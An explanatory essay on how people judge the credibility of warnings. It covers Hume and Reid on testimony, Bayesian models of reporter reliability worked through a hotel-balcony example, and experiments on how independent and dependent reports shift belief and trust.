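# How credibility is judged when people report warnings that others dismiss

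## Warnings, reports and what credibility means

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the gift of prophecy. When she refused his advances, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. Her name has become the usual word for a person whose true warnings others dismiss.

Unlike the audience of the Cassandra myth, people who receive a real warning don't know whether it is true. They often have little time to decide, and they judge the claim partly by judging the person who makes it. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of testimony, which means someone's statement that something is so, offered for others to believe. Some of them want a narrower definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* quotes an influential one by C. A. J. Coady, on which a statement counts as testimony only if it is evidence for what it states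 and the speaker has the relevant competence, authority or credentials. Critics of the evidence condition give the example of a man who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time. His listeners know that he is unreliable on the subject, so his statement is not evidence, but the critics say he has still testified. The broad definition is more useful for warnings, because the hearer usually has to find out whether the speaker is competent.

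Here, the reporter is the person who gives a warning, and the hearer is the person or body that must decide what to make of it. Reliability is how accurate the reporter's statements tend to be, and credibility is how reliable the hearer takes the reporter to be. A hearer can overestimate or underestimate a reporter's reliability. A reporter who is given less credibility than the evidence about him or her supports suffers a credibility deficit. When prejudice about the reporter's identity causes the deficit, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice.

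Reliability has two parts, competence and sincerity. Competence is being able to know the thing in question, and sincerity is saying what one believes. The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered both in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He asked whether it was more likely that a man who claimed to have seen a miracle should "deceive or be deceived", or that the miracle had happened.

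Suppose a driver's neighbour and her mechanic both tell her, falsely, that her brakes are about to fail. The neighbour believes it because he has noticed a squeal when she parks, but he knows nothing about cars and the noise comes from a pebble. The mechanic has had the wheels off and knows that the pads will last another year, but he wants the work. So the neighbour is sincere but not competent, and the mechanic is the reverse. Asking "How do you know?" would expose the neighbour's ignorance, but the mechanic has a fluent answer ready. Asking what each man stands to gain would expose the mechanic's motive but not the neighbour's mistake. People often confuse competence with sincerity when they discuss credibility, as when someone defends a witness's competence by saying that she would never lie.

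Even a hearer who judges credibility well can misjudge a speaker on a given day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in which Wilma has long known Fred to be a highly reliable speaker. Fred tells her that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. He has made this up, which he has never done before, but by luck Barney was there. Fred had earned his credibility and what he said was true, but he was insincere.

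### The four outcomes of a warning

A geologist warns a village that the slope above it will slide. She is right or wrong, and the village heeds her or doesn't.

| | The village heeds the warning | The village dismisses the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is true** | The slope comes down on empty houses | The slope comes down on people (a miss) |
| **The warning is false** | People leave their homes for nothing (a costly false alarm) | Nobody leaves and nothing happens (a false alarm that cost nothing) |

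People remember dismissed warnings better when the warnings turn out to be true. When a village dismisses a true warning, people die, and an inquiry later finds the geologist's letter in a file. Nobody investigates a slope that stayed where it was, so a false warning that the village dismissed is forgotten after a few years. True warnings that people heed can also go unrecognized, because if the village drains the slope in time and it holds, the geologist seems to have raised a false alarm. Hindsight adds to the effect, since people who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

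Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy wrote *Warnings*, a book about ignored experts. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the book began when he noticed how often an investigation after a disaster turns up an expert who saw it coming. He and Eddy conclude from case studies in a variety of fields that there is "a regular pattern" of people ignoring accurate warnings. The pattern may well be real, but cases found by starting from disasters can't show how often dismissing a warning is a mistake. Suppose officials in one field dismissed 1,000 warnings, of which ten were true, and officials in another dismissed twenty, of which ten were true. An author who starts from the disasters would find ten ignored experts in each field, even though the first group was wrong in 1% of its dismissals and the second in half. To tell the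 two fields apart, someone would also have to count the false warnings, and hardly anyone keeps a record of them.

This is a case of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that remain visible after a selection. The behavioural scientist Katy Milkman explains it in Scientific American's *The Perils of "Survivorship Bias"* with the example of a stranger who sends three letters, each correctly predicting whether a share will rise or fall. The sender needs no skill to do this. Starting with 8,000 names, the sender tells half that the share will rise and half that it will fall, then repeats this with those who received the correct prediction. After three rounds, 1,000 people have seen three correct predictions. Warnings can produce the same effect without any deception. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) points out that when enough people predict enough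 things, somebody will always have said something reasonably close to what happened.

The same gap weakens advice drawn from such lists about how to recognise a good warner. MIT News reports Clarke's finding that Cassandras repeatedly say they gave their data to other experts and invited them to prove it wrong, and that nobody could. Hearing this helps someone judge a warning only if people with mistaken warnings say it less often, and studying only vindicated warners can't show whether they do. A reviewer who writes as Bayesian Investor complained in *Book review* (2018) that only small portions of *Warnings* even attempt to describe how to recognise valuable warnings. He granted that Clarke and Eddy pick warnings to investigate with above-average skill, but he wasn't convinced that they had explained how they do it.

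The truth of a report also doesn't settle whether someone reasoned well in believing or dismissing it. In his essay on miracles, Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, which were true. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", because nothing he had experienced in a warm climate resembled water turning solid. Whether Hume is right depends on how much the strangeness of a claim should count against the person making it, which is the subject of the essay.

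### Not believing, not investigating, not acting

The table's single column for dismissal is too coarse. The villagers might think the geologist is wrong, decline to send anyone up the hill to look, or stay in their houses. These are separate decisions, and people often make one without the others.

People can act on a warning without believing it. Office workers leave the building when the fire alarm sounds, though most of them assume it's a drill. A landlord who is fairly sure that a smell in the hallway comes from the drains can still send someone to check with a gas meter. Roughly, a check is worth paying for when the chance that the warning is true, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, exceeds the cost of the check. If the chance is one in a hundred and the loss is $500,000, that product is $5,000, so a hearer who is 99% sure that the reporter is wrong still has no good reason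 to refuse a check that costs less.

Hume describes learned people who rightly disbelieved the false prophet Alexander, but whose disbelief did very little good. Alexander began his career in Paphlagonia, where, according to Lucian, the people were ignorant enough to believe anything. Learned people elsewhere dismissed the imposture, "contented, in general, to deride its absurdity," and didn't bother to collect the particular facts that would have refuted it. People at a distance therefore heard exaggerated stories and had no better information.

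Belief without action is the hardest of these to see from outside. Clarke gives two reasons why decision makers fail to respond to experts. They ask who else in the field agrees, and they discount a danger because it has never happened before, which he calls "first occurrence syndrome". Such discounting is a kind of disbelief. Asking who else agrees may be disbelief too, but it may also come from an official who finds the expert convincing and doesn't want to be the only one who acted on her word. More proof that the expert is reliable wouldn't move that official. When somebody complains that an organisation dismissed a warning, it helps to ask which of the three decisions they mean, because only disbelief is strictly a matter of credibility.

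### Whether trust is earned or given by default

Philosophers disagree about how far a hearer should trust a reporter he knows nothing about, and they usually trace the dispute to Hume and his contemporary Thomas Reid.

For Hume, trust in testimony comes only from experience. It rests on "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", just as we expect better weather in June than in December because of past Junes and Decembers. If experience had not taught us that people mostly have decent memories, tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood, we would have no reason to listen to them. Reductionism, the modern descendant of this view, holds that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has no outstanding reason to doubt the testimony and has positive reasons to think it reliable, reasons that don't ultimately rest on more testimony. O'Brien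 (2020), in *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*, notes that participants in today's debate portray Hume as its founding reductionist, so the label is an interpretation of him.

Reid argues in *The Philosophy of Reid* that trust comes before experience, which only limits it. He thinks nature has given people "a disposition to confide in the veracity of others", which he calls the principle of credulity, to match a natural tendency to speak the truth. Even great liars, he says, tell a hundred truths for every lie, because people need a motive only to lie. His best argument is that if trust came from reasoning and experience, small children would believe nothing and become more trusting as they grew, whereas they believe everything at first and become more suspicious later. He adds that most people could not find reasons to believe even a thousandth of what others tell them.

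This is good evidence about where trust comes from but weaker evidence that trust is justified, since a critic can agree that children are born trusting and still ask whether adults should be. Reid's modern followers, the non-reductionists, answer that we are entitled to believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, states this as a rule, "Accept others' assertions", with exceptions that people learn over time. People learn different exceptions, so they can respond differently to the same report.

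Both views face awkward cases. A reductionist who wants evidence that testimony in general is reliable has to check Alice's word against Bill's, and then needs Carly to vouch for Bill. Asking only for evidence about this speaker on this occasion avoids the circle, but then it is hard to see how a traveller in a foreign city could be justified in believing a passer-by who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. The awkward case for the non-reductionist is a notebook that aliens drop on the pavement, with an entry in what appears to be English saying that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the entry, but believing it still seems silly.

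Suppose a stranger flags down a car at night and says that the bridge ahead is out. On Reid's view, the driver should believe him unless she notices something amiss. On Hume's view, she needs reasons first, but she probably has some, since people rarely stop cars at night to lie about bridges. (The philosopher Tim Kenyon defends reductionism in roughly this way, arguing that a hearer who knows nothing about the speaker still knows a lot about the situation.) She should brake on either view. Now suppose the stranger says instead that the bridge will collapse in March because of a flaw that every engineer has missed. The two views roughly agree here too, because a follower of Reid can treat the oddity of the claim as a reason to doubt it, in which case the presumption in the stranger's favor lapses and he needs evidence.

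Followers of Hume and followers of Reid disagree most about cases like an unsigned letter that makes an ordinary-sounding claim about a faulty part, where the reader knows nothing about the writer. Hume's followers hold that she has no reason to believe the claim until the writer gives her one, while Reid's hold that she may believe it unless she finds a reason not to. Some philosophers think that findings from social psychology count against the Humean view, because people seem to be poor at telling when a statement is false and so can't easily get the reasons it requires. Others read the evidence differently. If people are poor at this, Reid's followers have a problem too, since presuming that a statement is true is safe only for hearers who notice when they should stop. Both views are about belief, so a reader who doesn't believe the letter can still send someone to look at the part.

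### What the reporter saw and what the reporter makes of it

Most warnings contain several claims, not just the single claim to accept or reject considered so far. In Reid's example, a farmer finds his stable door broken open and some of his horses gone, and concludes that a thief has taken them. He saw the door and the empty stalls, but he inferred the thief. That inference could be wrong even if he described the door and the stalls accurately, since perhaps his brother forced a jammed door and borrowed the horses.

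Reid admits that conclusions of this sort are so close to perception that it is hard to draw the line between them. The line also moves with training. A shepherd can tell every sheep in his flock apart by looking, and a sailor can see how much a ship can carry and how far away it is, where a non-sailor would have to guess. So when an experienced nurse says that a patient "looks wrong", her report may be closer to an observation than it sounds, even if she can't say what she is responding to.

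In another of Reid's examples, a child runs away from the surgeon who inoculated him. The surgeon did hurt him, but the child is wrong to treat him as a threat. Reid does not think this is much of a fault, because the same habit of mind keeps a burnt child away from fire. He thinks it is better for the child to flee the surgeon than not to fear the fire. In the terms used above, he accepts a false alarm to avoid a miss.

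The opposite error is also possible. A tenant reports a smell of gas and says the boiler must be leaking. The smell comes from the drains, but the boiler really is leaking carbon monoxide, which has no smell. A plumber who traces the smell to the drains and goes home has correctly ruled out a smell of gas but left the tenant in danger.

Reid, in *Judgment*, separates giving testimony from expressing a judgement, and thinks that the content and setting of a remark make it easy to tell which the speaker intends. This is mostly true in a courtroom, where the witness gives testimony and the judge gives judgement. A person giving a warning tends to do both at once. "This dam is going to fail" may combine a report of a crack the speaker saw, a theory of what caused it, and a forecast, which has to be a judgement because the collapse hasn't happened yet. The speaker's competence can differ from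 one part to the next. A caretaker who walks the dam every morning is the best authority on when the crack appeared, but may have no idea why it did. If he blames it on a curse, an engineer still has reason to inspect the crack.

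## How one report of an unlikely event should be weighed

A hotel's new handyman tells the manager that the balcony of room 214 is about to come away from the wall. Surveyors find about one in a hundred balconies of that age and design unsafe, so before his report, this one was probably safe. The manager has to judge how likely it is that the balcony is unsafe and how far to trust the handyman. She has to judge these together, because his warning is also evidence about how reliable he is.

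The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann answer both questions with one calculation in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They wrote about scientific instruments, but the same reasoning applies to people. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. They also simplify drastically by assuming that a reliable source is always right and that an unreliable one is a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the facts.

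### The calculation

The manager needs three numbers. The prior probability of the claim, h, is 1%. She puts the chance that the handyman is reliable, r, at 70%, since he came with a decent reference. She guesses that the chance an unreliable handyman would call this balcony unsafe whatever its condition, a, is 10%. It helps to imagine 10,000 such balconies, each with its own handyman.

| Balcony | Handyman | Chance of this case and a report | Reports from 10,000 balconies |
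|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Reliable | hr | 70 |
| Unsafe | Unreliable | h(1 − r)a | 3 |
| Sound | Reliable | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | Unreliable | (1 − h)(1 − r)a | 297 |

The third column adds up to hr + a(1 − r), which is the chance of getting a report at all. Dividing the two "unsafe" rows by that total gives the new probability of the claim, and dividing the two "reliable" rows by it gives the new level of trust:

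P(true | report) = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

P(reliable | report) = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

Of the 370 reports, 73 are true and 70 come from reliable handymen. So the manager's belief that the balcony is unsafe should rise from 1% to about 20%, while her trust in the handyman should fall from 70% to about 19%.

Trust falls because a reliable handyman calls a balcony unsafe only when it is, which is one time in a hundred, while an unreliable one calls it unsafe one time in ten. The report is therefore more typical of an unreliable handyman. In general, trust falls whenever h is less than a. (The new level of trust is below r exactly when h < hr + a(1 − r). Subtracting hr from both sides and dividing by 1 − r gives h < a.) Belief in the claim rises whatever the numbers, as long as the reporter has some chance of being reliable and the hearer isn't already certain.

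So the manager can reasonably trust the handyman less than she did that morning and also worry more about the balcony. In this model a reliable handyman is always right, so a 19% chance that he is reliable means at least a 19% chance that the balcony is unsafe. The total is slightly higher because he could also be unreliable and right by luck. If the manager notices only her loss of trust, she may dismiss the report. But she contradicts herself if she thinks there is about a one in five chance that he knows what he's talking about and no real chance that the balcony will fall.

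A subtler mistake is to count the claim's unlikelihood twice. The manager lowers her trust in the handyman to 19% after weighing his unlikely report, then uses that figure to weigh the same report again. This gives the claim a probability of about 3% instead of 20%. Done once, the calculation multiplies the odds on the claim by (r + a(1 − r)) / a(1 − r), which is about 24. h doesn't appear in that expression because the claim's unlikelihood is already in the starting odds of 1 to 99. The lower figure for trust is the right one to use when the handyman reports something else.

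### What an unreliable reporter would have said anyway

People mostly argue about *h* and *r* when they disagree about a warning, but *a* can matter more than either. If an unreliable handyman would call the balcony unsafe half the time, the manager should put the chance that it is unsafe at only 5%. If he would do so one time in a hundred, she should put it at 70%, and if one time in a thousand, at 96%. In that last case, her trust in him should also rise to 96%, even though the claim was just as unlikely before he made it. She should therefore ask how often someone who knew nothing about balconies would call this one unsafe.

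This also explains why some very improbable reports are easy to believe. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, points out that an outcome can have a low prior only because it is specific, as with the winning number in a fair lottery, and that a witness who reports such an outcome loses no credibility. Suppose the builder has admitted to using the wrong bolts on exactly one of the hotel's 300 balconies, and the handyman says it is the one at room 214. The prior for that balcony is 1 in 300, but a handyman who was guessing would also pick it about one time in 300, so h equals a and trust stays at 70%. The manager should therefore think it about 70% likely that the handyman is right.

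Suppose the man who made the report has been trying for weeks to get the guest out of room 214. If he is unreliable, he might well name that balcony half the time. The prior is still 1 in 300, but the manager should now think there is only about a 2% chance that the report is true. A hearer who asks "what are the odds of that?" about a detailed warning may not be comparing the detail with anything. She should consider how likely she would be to hear the same detail from someone who was making it up.

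McGrew also argues that a witness whose credibility falls can still substantially confirm what he says, as the handyman does in the original example.

### Signs of danger, and reliable people who make mistakes

The formulas above assume that the handyman reports the danger itself. More often a reporter has seen a sign of it, like the caretaker who finds a crack in a dam. Bovens and Hartmann's full model allows for this. It has a hypothesis, a testable consequence of the hypothesis, and a report of the consequence. The consequence has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false, and the probability of the hypothesis after the report is

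h(pr + a(1 − r)) / (hr(p − q) + qr + a(1 − r)).

Setting p to 1 and q to 0 gives back the simpler formula.

Suppose the handyman says only that there is a crack where the balcony meets the wall, and that 90% of unsafe balconies and 5% of sound ones have such a crack. With the other numbers unchanged, the manager should now think it about 60% likely that the crack is there and about 9% likely that the balcony is unsafe, and her trust in the handyman should fall only from 70% to 58%. He loses less of her trust because cracks are more common than unsafe balconies. He also hasn't claimed to know more than he saw. So someone who hears a frightening conclusion can help the reporter by asking what he observed, since the observation may be much easier to believe.

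The assumption that reliable people are always right needs loosening too. An article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science contrasts models in which an unreliable source's reports are unrelated to the facts with its own, in which even a reliable source makes random errors and a biased one still responds somewhat to the facts. Suppose that reliable handymen wrongly condemn one sound balcony in a hundred. That adds about 69 false reports to the 370. The manager's belief should then end up at about 17%, not far below the original figure, but her trust should end up at 32% instead of 19%, because a false report could now be a competent man's one-off mistake. People often overlook this possibility and treat a report they don't believe as proof that the person is a crank.

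The model also treats the reporter's reliability as independent of whether the claim is true. This is usually sensible, since a loose balcony doesn't make a handyman better or worse at his job. A tenant who says that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide is an exception. The gas causes confusion, so if she sounds confused, that counts against her reliability but in favour of her claim.

### Hume on miracles

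In his essay on miracles, Hume applies a test to testimony that looks much like this calculation. He holds that testimony establishes a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. One way to put this in Bovens and Hartmann's terms is to compare the first two rows of the table with the last two, since a claim is more likely true than false if true reports would outnumber false ones. The handyman's report fails this test, with 73 true reports against 297 false ones, but it would pass if the prior were above about 4%.

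The lower the prior, the more certain the hearer must be that the reporter is reliable. If the prior is one in a million and *a* is still 10%, the hearer would have to be about 99.999% sure beforehand. Hardly anybody deserves that much trust, so if miracles are that improbable, Hume's doubts about any single witness to one are justified. Philosophers still argue over whether this is what he meant and whether his argument works. John Earman criticized it in *Hume's Abject Failure*, and Robert Fogelin published *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* three years later.

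More important for warnings, Hume asks whether testimony is enough to establish a claim. He says that the hearer should subtract the weaker side from the stronger and believe the stronger with whatever force is left. The weaker side may still be true, which a reader could easily overlook. In the balcony example, false reports outnumber true ones four to one, so there is a one in five chance that the balcony is unsafe. That isn't enough for a historian to write that the balcony was loose, but the manager doesn't need to meet a historian's standard when deciding whether to let a guest stand on it.

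Hume also weighs testimony against experience of the ordinary course of nature, although most of what anyone knows about the ordinary course of nature comes from other people. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) builds this into a model. The hearer in the model doesn't know how often the uncommon event happens or how often testimony is false (up to a ceiling of 20%), and has to estimate both partly from reports, including some that turned out to be wrong. A hearer who concludes that people often misreport things can't keep treating all reports of ordinary events as reliable. The manager got her prior of one in a hundred from surveyors. If she decides that people who report on balconies are careless, the surveyors may have been careless too, which makes her prior less certain than it looked.

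### Sources that count as evidence for the opposite

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reporter is at worst useless, but the philosopher Erik Olsson, working with Staffan Angere, developed a model in which a report can count as evidence against what it claims. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) compares the two models and calls a source of this kind anti-reliable. It gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another. If a buyer thinks the dealer is trying to get rid of the worse car, she will take his word as evidence that the other car is better.

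In Olsson's model, the hearer spreads her belief over every possible degree of accuracy, from always wrong to always right, instead of classing a source as simply reliable or unreliable. She revises that spread with each report. If m is its average and h is her initial confidence that a claim is true, a report that the claim is true changes her confidence to hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)). The report changes nothing when m is one half, and lowers her confidence when m is less than that. For example, if she starts at 50% and puts the source's accuracy at 30%, hearing him say yes leaves her 30% confident that the answer is yes.

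The formula suits a person answering a yes-or-no question better than one volunteering a warning. If a source is 66% accurate on both true and false claims, he says yes to 34% of the false ones, so his yes would raise a 1% prior to only about 2%. The handyman's report raised it to 20% because the manager thought there was only a 3% chance that he would condemn a sound balcony (the 30% chance that he is unreliable, multiplied by a). Someone who volunteers one alarming claim out of the thousands he could make is usually like the handyman, in that he is unlikely to make that particular claim if it is false.

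It is also hard to be anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than a guesser. A person has to know the truth and hide it, or hold a theory that gets things systematically backwards. Someone who complains about every balcony in the building isn't anti-reliable, so his complaint about room 214 is evidence neither that the balcony is loose nor that it is sound.

Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason in either of these ways. Participants read short texts on six topics, in which a reliable or an unreliable source made an expected or an unexpected claim. In one text, Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, one group rated how convincing the claim was before and after learning who made it, and another rated how reliable the source was before and after learning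 what he or she said.

In Experiment 1b, with 131 people, an unexpected claim lowered the source's rated reliability by 1.12 points, and an expected one raised it by 0.45. The participants had not been told that the unexpected claims were false. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 79 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Expected claims again raised reliability, by 0.51 points, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2. The credible values ranged from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, which is too uncertain to confirm an effect or rule one out. One possible reason is that the Mechanical Turk participants didn't find the unexpected claims very unexpected. In the companion experiment on the same website, people rated those claims 4.31 on average before hearing who had made them, compared with 2.96 in the original, and people have little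 reason to lower a source's reliability rating over a claim they place near the middle of the scale.

A third experiment, with 416 people, did not ask about reliability directly. Participants heard a source make an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a second, neutral claim from the same source, such as that a new medicine prevents heart attacks. They found the second claim 0.64 points more convincing after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. A separate group rated the neutral claim on its own, but comparisons with that group were inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the expected claims raised the source's credibility or the unexpected ones lowered it.

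The results on belief favoured Olsson's model. Learning that a claim came from an unreliable source lowered its rating by 0.72 points in the first study of 99 people and by 1.73 in the replication, whereas Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts no change. But people who read a claim with no source may assume that an ordinary person made it, and believe it a little more for that reason. Learning that the source is a drug addict would remove that extra belief and lower the rating, even if they gave his word no weight. The addict was also recommending valium, which probably made him less credible. The experiments also leave open whether a person's belief in a claim can rise as their trust in its source falls, because different people rated the claims and the sources.

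### When the hearer's prior is wrong

All these calculations start from h, and h may be badly wrong. Hume defended the Indian prince who refused to believe reports of frost, but added in a note that people in a hot country have never seen water in a Russian winter, and so can't reasonably be sure what it would do there. The formula gives the same answer whether a prior is low because someone has looked and found nothing or because nobody has looked. If the prince had put the probability of frost at zero, it would have stayed at zero however many honest travellers reported it.

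Suppose two hotel managers, Ana and Ruth, get the same report from equally promising handymen, with r at 70% and a at 10% as before. Ana has heard that balconies by this builder keep failing, and her prior is 10%. Ruth hasn't, and her prior is one in a thousand. Ana ends up 73% confident that the balcony is unsafe, and her trust in her handyman doesn't change. Ruth ends up about 2% confident, and her trust in her handyman also falls to about 2%.

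A month later both handymen report a fault in the wiring, which an unreliable handyman would again do one time in ten. The report multiplies Ana's odds that the wiring is faulty by 24, but Ruth's by only about 1.2, so Ruth hardly changes her mind. If she was wrong about the balcony, that mistake now leads her to discount the warning about the wiring too, even though she has followed the rules of probability. People who report events that her prior makes unlikely are best placed to correct it if it is wrong, but she trusts them less each time they do so.

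On Olsson's model, a hearer can come to treat a source's claim as evidence for the opposite without having checked anything he said. A hearer might start out fairly trusting, with estimates of the source's accuracy that lean towards the high end and average 67%. If he makes a claim to which she gave a 1% chance, her average falls to about 50%. A different claim that she finds equally unlikely lowers it to about 40%. If he then takes a side on a question where she was evenly split, she should move to 60% confidence in the other side, even though he may have been right all three times.

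Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, distinguish this way of estimating reliability, which they call expectation-based, from an outcome-based one. For an outcome-based estimate, the maker of a pregnancy test tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts the hits and false alarms, without using anyone's opinion about which women looked pregnant. But such estimates need repeated cases with known outcomes, which a witness in a trial, or a person warning of something that has never happened, usually can't supply. Judging such people by how plausible they sound may be all the hearer can do, and some philosophers regard it as the rational response.

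Adjusting trust in a source may not help the hearer much, though. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of agents who received evidence about a single claim, some of it directly and some from one another. Some agents used Olsson's rule to adjust their trust, while others assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time. Adjusting trust made surprisingly little difference to the accuracy of the agents' beliefs, but it made groups polarise more often, meaning that a group ended with at least one agent almost certain the claim was true and another almost certain it was false. Among agents who didn't communicate, those with fixed trust never polarised, but those who adjusted their trust sometimes did. All the agents started out undecided and had no pride or loyalties to protect. So when two camps of people dismiss each other's warnings, neither is necessarily arguing in bad faith.

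How much harm a wrong estimate of reliability does depends on whether the hearer at least gets the direction right. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, found conditions in which people who misjudge the quality of their evidence still reach accurate beliefs, and others in which no strategy helps. As the 2024 paper explains the favourable case, a hearer with plenty of independent evidence will get to the truth even if she misjudges how strong each piece is, provided that she knows which side it supports. Ruth could still recover in this way, because a factor of 1.2 is small but points in the right direction. A hearer who has come to treat a truthful reporter as anti-reliable can't, since every true thing he says takes her further from the truth. (What several reporters can add is a separate question.)

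The same process can also make a hearer trust a source too much. Each time he tells her something she already half believes, she finds him more credible, and his credibility then strengthens the belief. If she starts out trusting a consistent liar a little, his lies will agree with one another and soon with her own beliefs. She can check him only against her own expectations, so she may never discover that he is lying.

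A hearer who suspects she is in Ruth's position can ask what her distrust is based on. If the handyman has condemned sound balconies before, she has a reason to distrust him that doesn't depend on her prior belief about this one. If her only complaint is that he keeps saying the balcony is loose, her distrust comes from her belief that it is sound, and she shouldn't count it as a second reason for leaving the balcony alone.

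## What a second report adds, and when it adds little

After the handyman's report, the hotel manager thinks there is about a 20% chance that the balcony of room 214 is unsafe, and her trust in him has dropped from 70% to 19%. That afternoon a painter working on the front of the building tells her the same thing. He has never spoken to the handyman, and she would have put his reliability at 70% too. Her belief that the balcony is unsafe should now rise to about 86%, and her trust in the handyman should rise to about 82%, which is higher than before he made his report.

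To see why, imagine the 10,000 balconies again, each with a handyman and a painter. Either man will report an unsafe balcony 73% of the time (a 70% chance that he is reliable, plus a 3% chance that he is unreliable and names it anyway) and a sound one 3% of the time. Both men therefore report 100 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 53.3 of the unsafe balconies and 9,900 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 8.9 of the sound ones. That makes 62.2 joint reports, of which 86% are true. The handyman is reliable in 100 × 0.7 × 0.73 = 51.1 of them, or 82%. In symbols:

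P(true | two reports) = h(r + a(1 − r))² / [h(r + a(1 − r))² + (1 − h)(a(1 − r))²]

P(first reporter reliable | two reports) = hr(r + a(1 − r)) / [h(r + a(1 − r))² + (1 − h)(a(1 − r))²]

| Independent reports | Chance that the balcony is unsafe | Trust in the handyman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 70% |
| One | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 99% | 95% |

The handyman lost the manager's trust because his report looked like a bad guess. Two bad guessers seldom pick the same sound balcony, so once the painter agrees with him, the likeliest explanation is that both men know what they are talking about. The painter's report should therefore restore the manager's trust in the handyman, even though the handyman himself has done nothing more to earn it.

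### Repeats and shared mistakes

All this assumes that the two reports are independent, meaning that, given the actual state of the balcony, one report doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose instead that the painter heard about the balcony from the handyman and passed it on without looking. He would have done so whether or not it was true, so he would repeat all 370 reports in the original calculation, and 73 of them would still be true. The manager's belief should therefore stay at 20% and her trust in the handyman at 19%. If she mistakes the painter's report for an independent one, her belief will wrongly rise to 86%.

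Even a small chance that the painter was only repeating what he had heard makes his report much weaker evidence. If that chance is one in ten, her belief should rise to 59% instead of 86%, and if it is one in two, to only 29%. The drop is steep because men who look for themselves so rarely agree on a false report that even a little copying accounts for most of the false agreement. She therefore learns more by asking the painter whether anyone had mentioned the balcony to him than by asking how sure he is. Likewise, when a group of AI company staff sign a letter or many users complain at once, the number of people matters less than how many of them looked for themselves.

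Some repeated reports add information. If a foreman hears twenty complaints a month from the handyman and passes on only the one he has checked, his decision to pass it on is evidence for that complaint.

Reports from people who have never met may also not be independent. Suppose the handyman and the painter learned to inspect balconies on the same course, so either both are reliable or both are unreliable. If a bad course leaves them guessing separately, the manager should be about 70% confident that the balcony is unsafe. But a bad course may teach them both the same mistake, such as taking a rust stain as a sign of a loose bolt. Both men would then report the same safe balconies as unsafe, and the painter's report would again leave the manager's confidence at 20%.

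### How people treat agreement

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested whether people reason this way. They told 100 participants that, historically, the UK stock market had a 5% chance of falling by more than 30% within six months. On average, the participants put the chance of such a crash in the next six months at 29%. They then read that an economist was completely certain a crash was coming, and then that a second and a third economist agreed.

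After the first report, participants trusted the economist less but thought a crash more likely. The same people rated both the claim and the source, so this fills a gap left by Collins and colleagues' experiments. Trust in the first economist recovered as the other two agreed with him, ending at 0.62, close to its starting value of 0.64. Participants rated him about as highly as the other two, even though he had said nothing more.

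Belief in a crash had by then reached 0.65. Participants next considered two continuations of the story. In both, the three economists had studied at the same school and used the same economic models. If the school had an excellent reputation, belief fell to 0.55. If it was known for sloppy teaching and outdated methods, belief fell to 0.32, almost back to where it had been before anyone spoke.

These movements are in the direction that Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts, but much smaller. Given the participants' average starting figures, the model puts belief in a crash at 90% or more after three independent reports, even if an unreliable economist would always predict one. The participants' caution may have been reasonable, because the model unrealistically assumes that a reliable economist is never wrong about crashes, and participants may have suspected from the start that economists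 copy one another. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (2020) found that participants were similarly cautious, distinguishing dependent from independent sources but treating what other people told them as much weaker evidence than their own experience.

In one result that doesn't fit the model, participants held a bad source's support against a claim. In a parallel story, biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, which participants already thought likely, at 0.77. Three reports raised this to 0.81, but learning that the biologists came from a bad school lowered it to 0.64. In the model, a useless source leaves the hearer's belief unchanged, so the rating shouldn't have fallen below 0.77. Perhaps participants took the biologists' prediction as evidence against growth, or perhaps they forgot their own reasons for expecting it.

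*The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports two follow-up experiments with 100 people each. In both, trust in the first economist fell and then recovered. In the second experiment, about half the participants learned that the economists had attended the same school, but not whether it was a good one. The rest learned that the economists had attended different schools. Belief in a crash fell in the same-school group but not in the other. A direct comparison of the two groups was inconclusive for the crash but showed a clear difference for the salmon.

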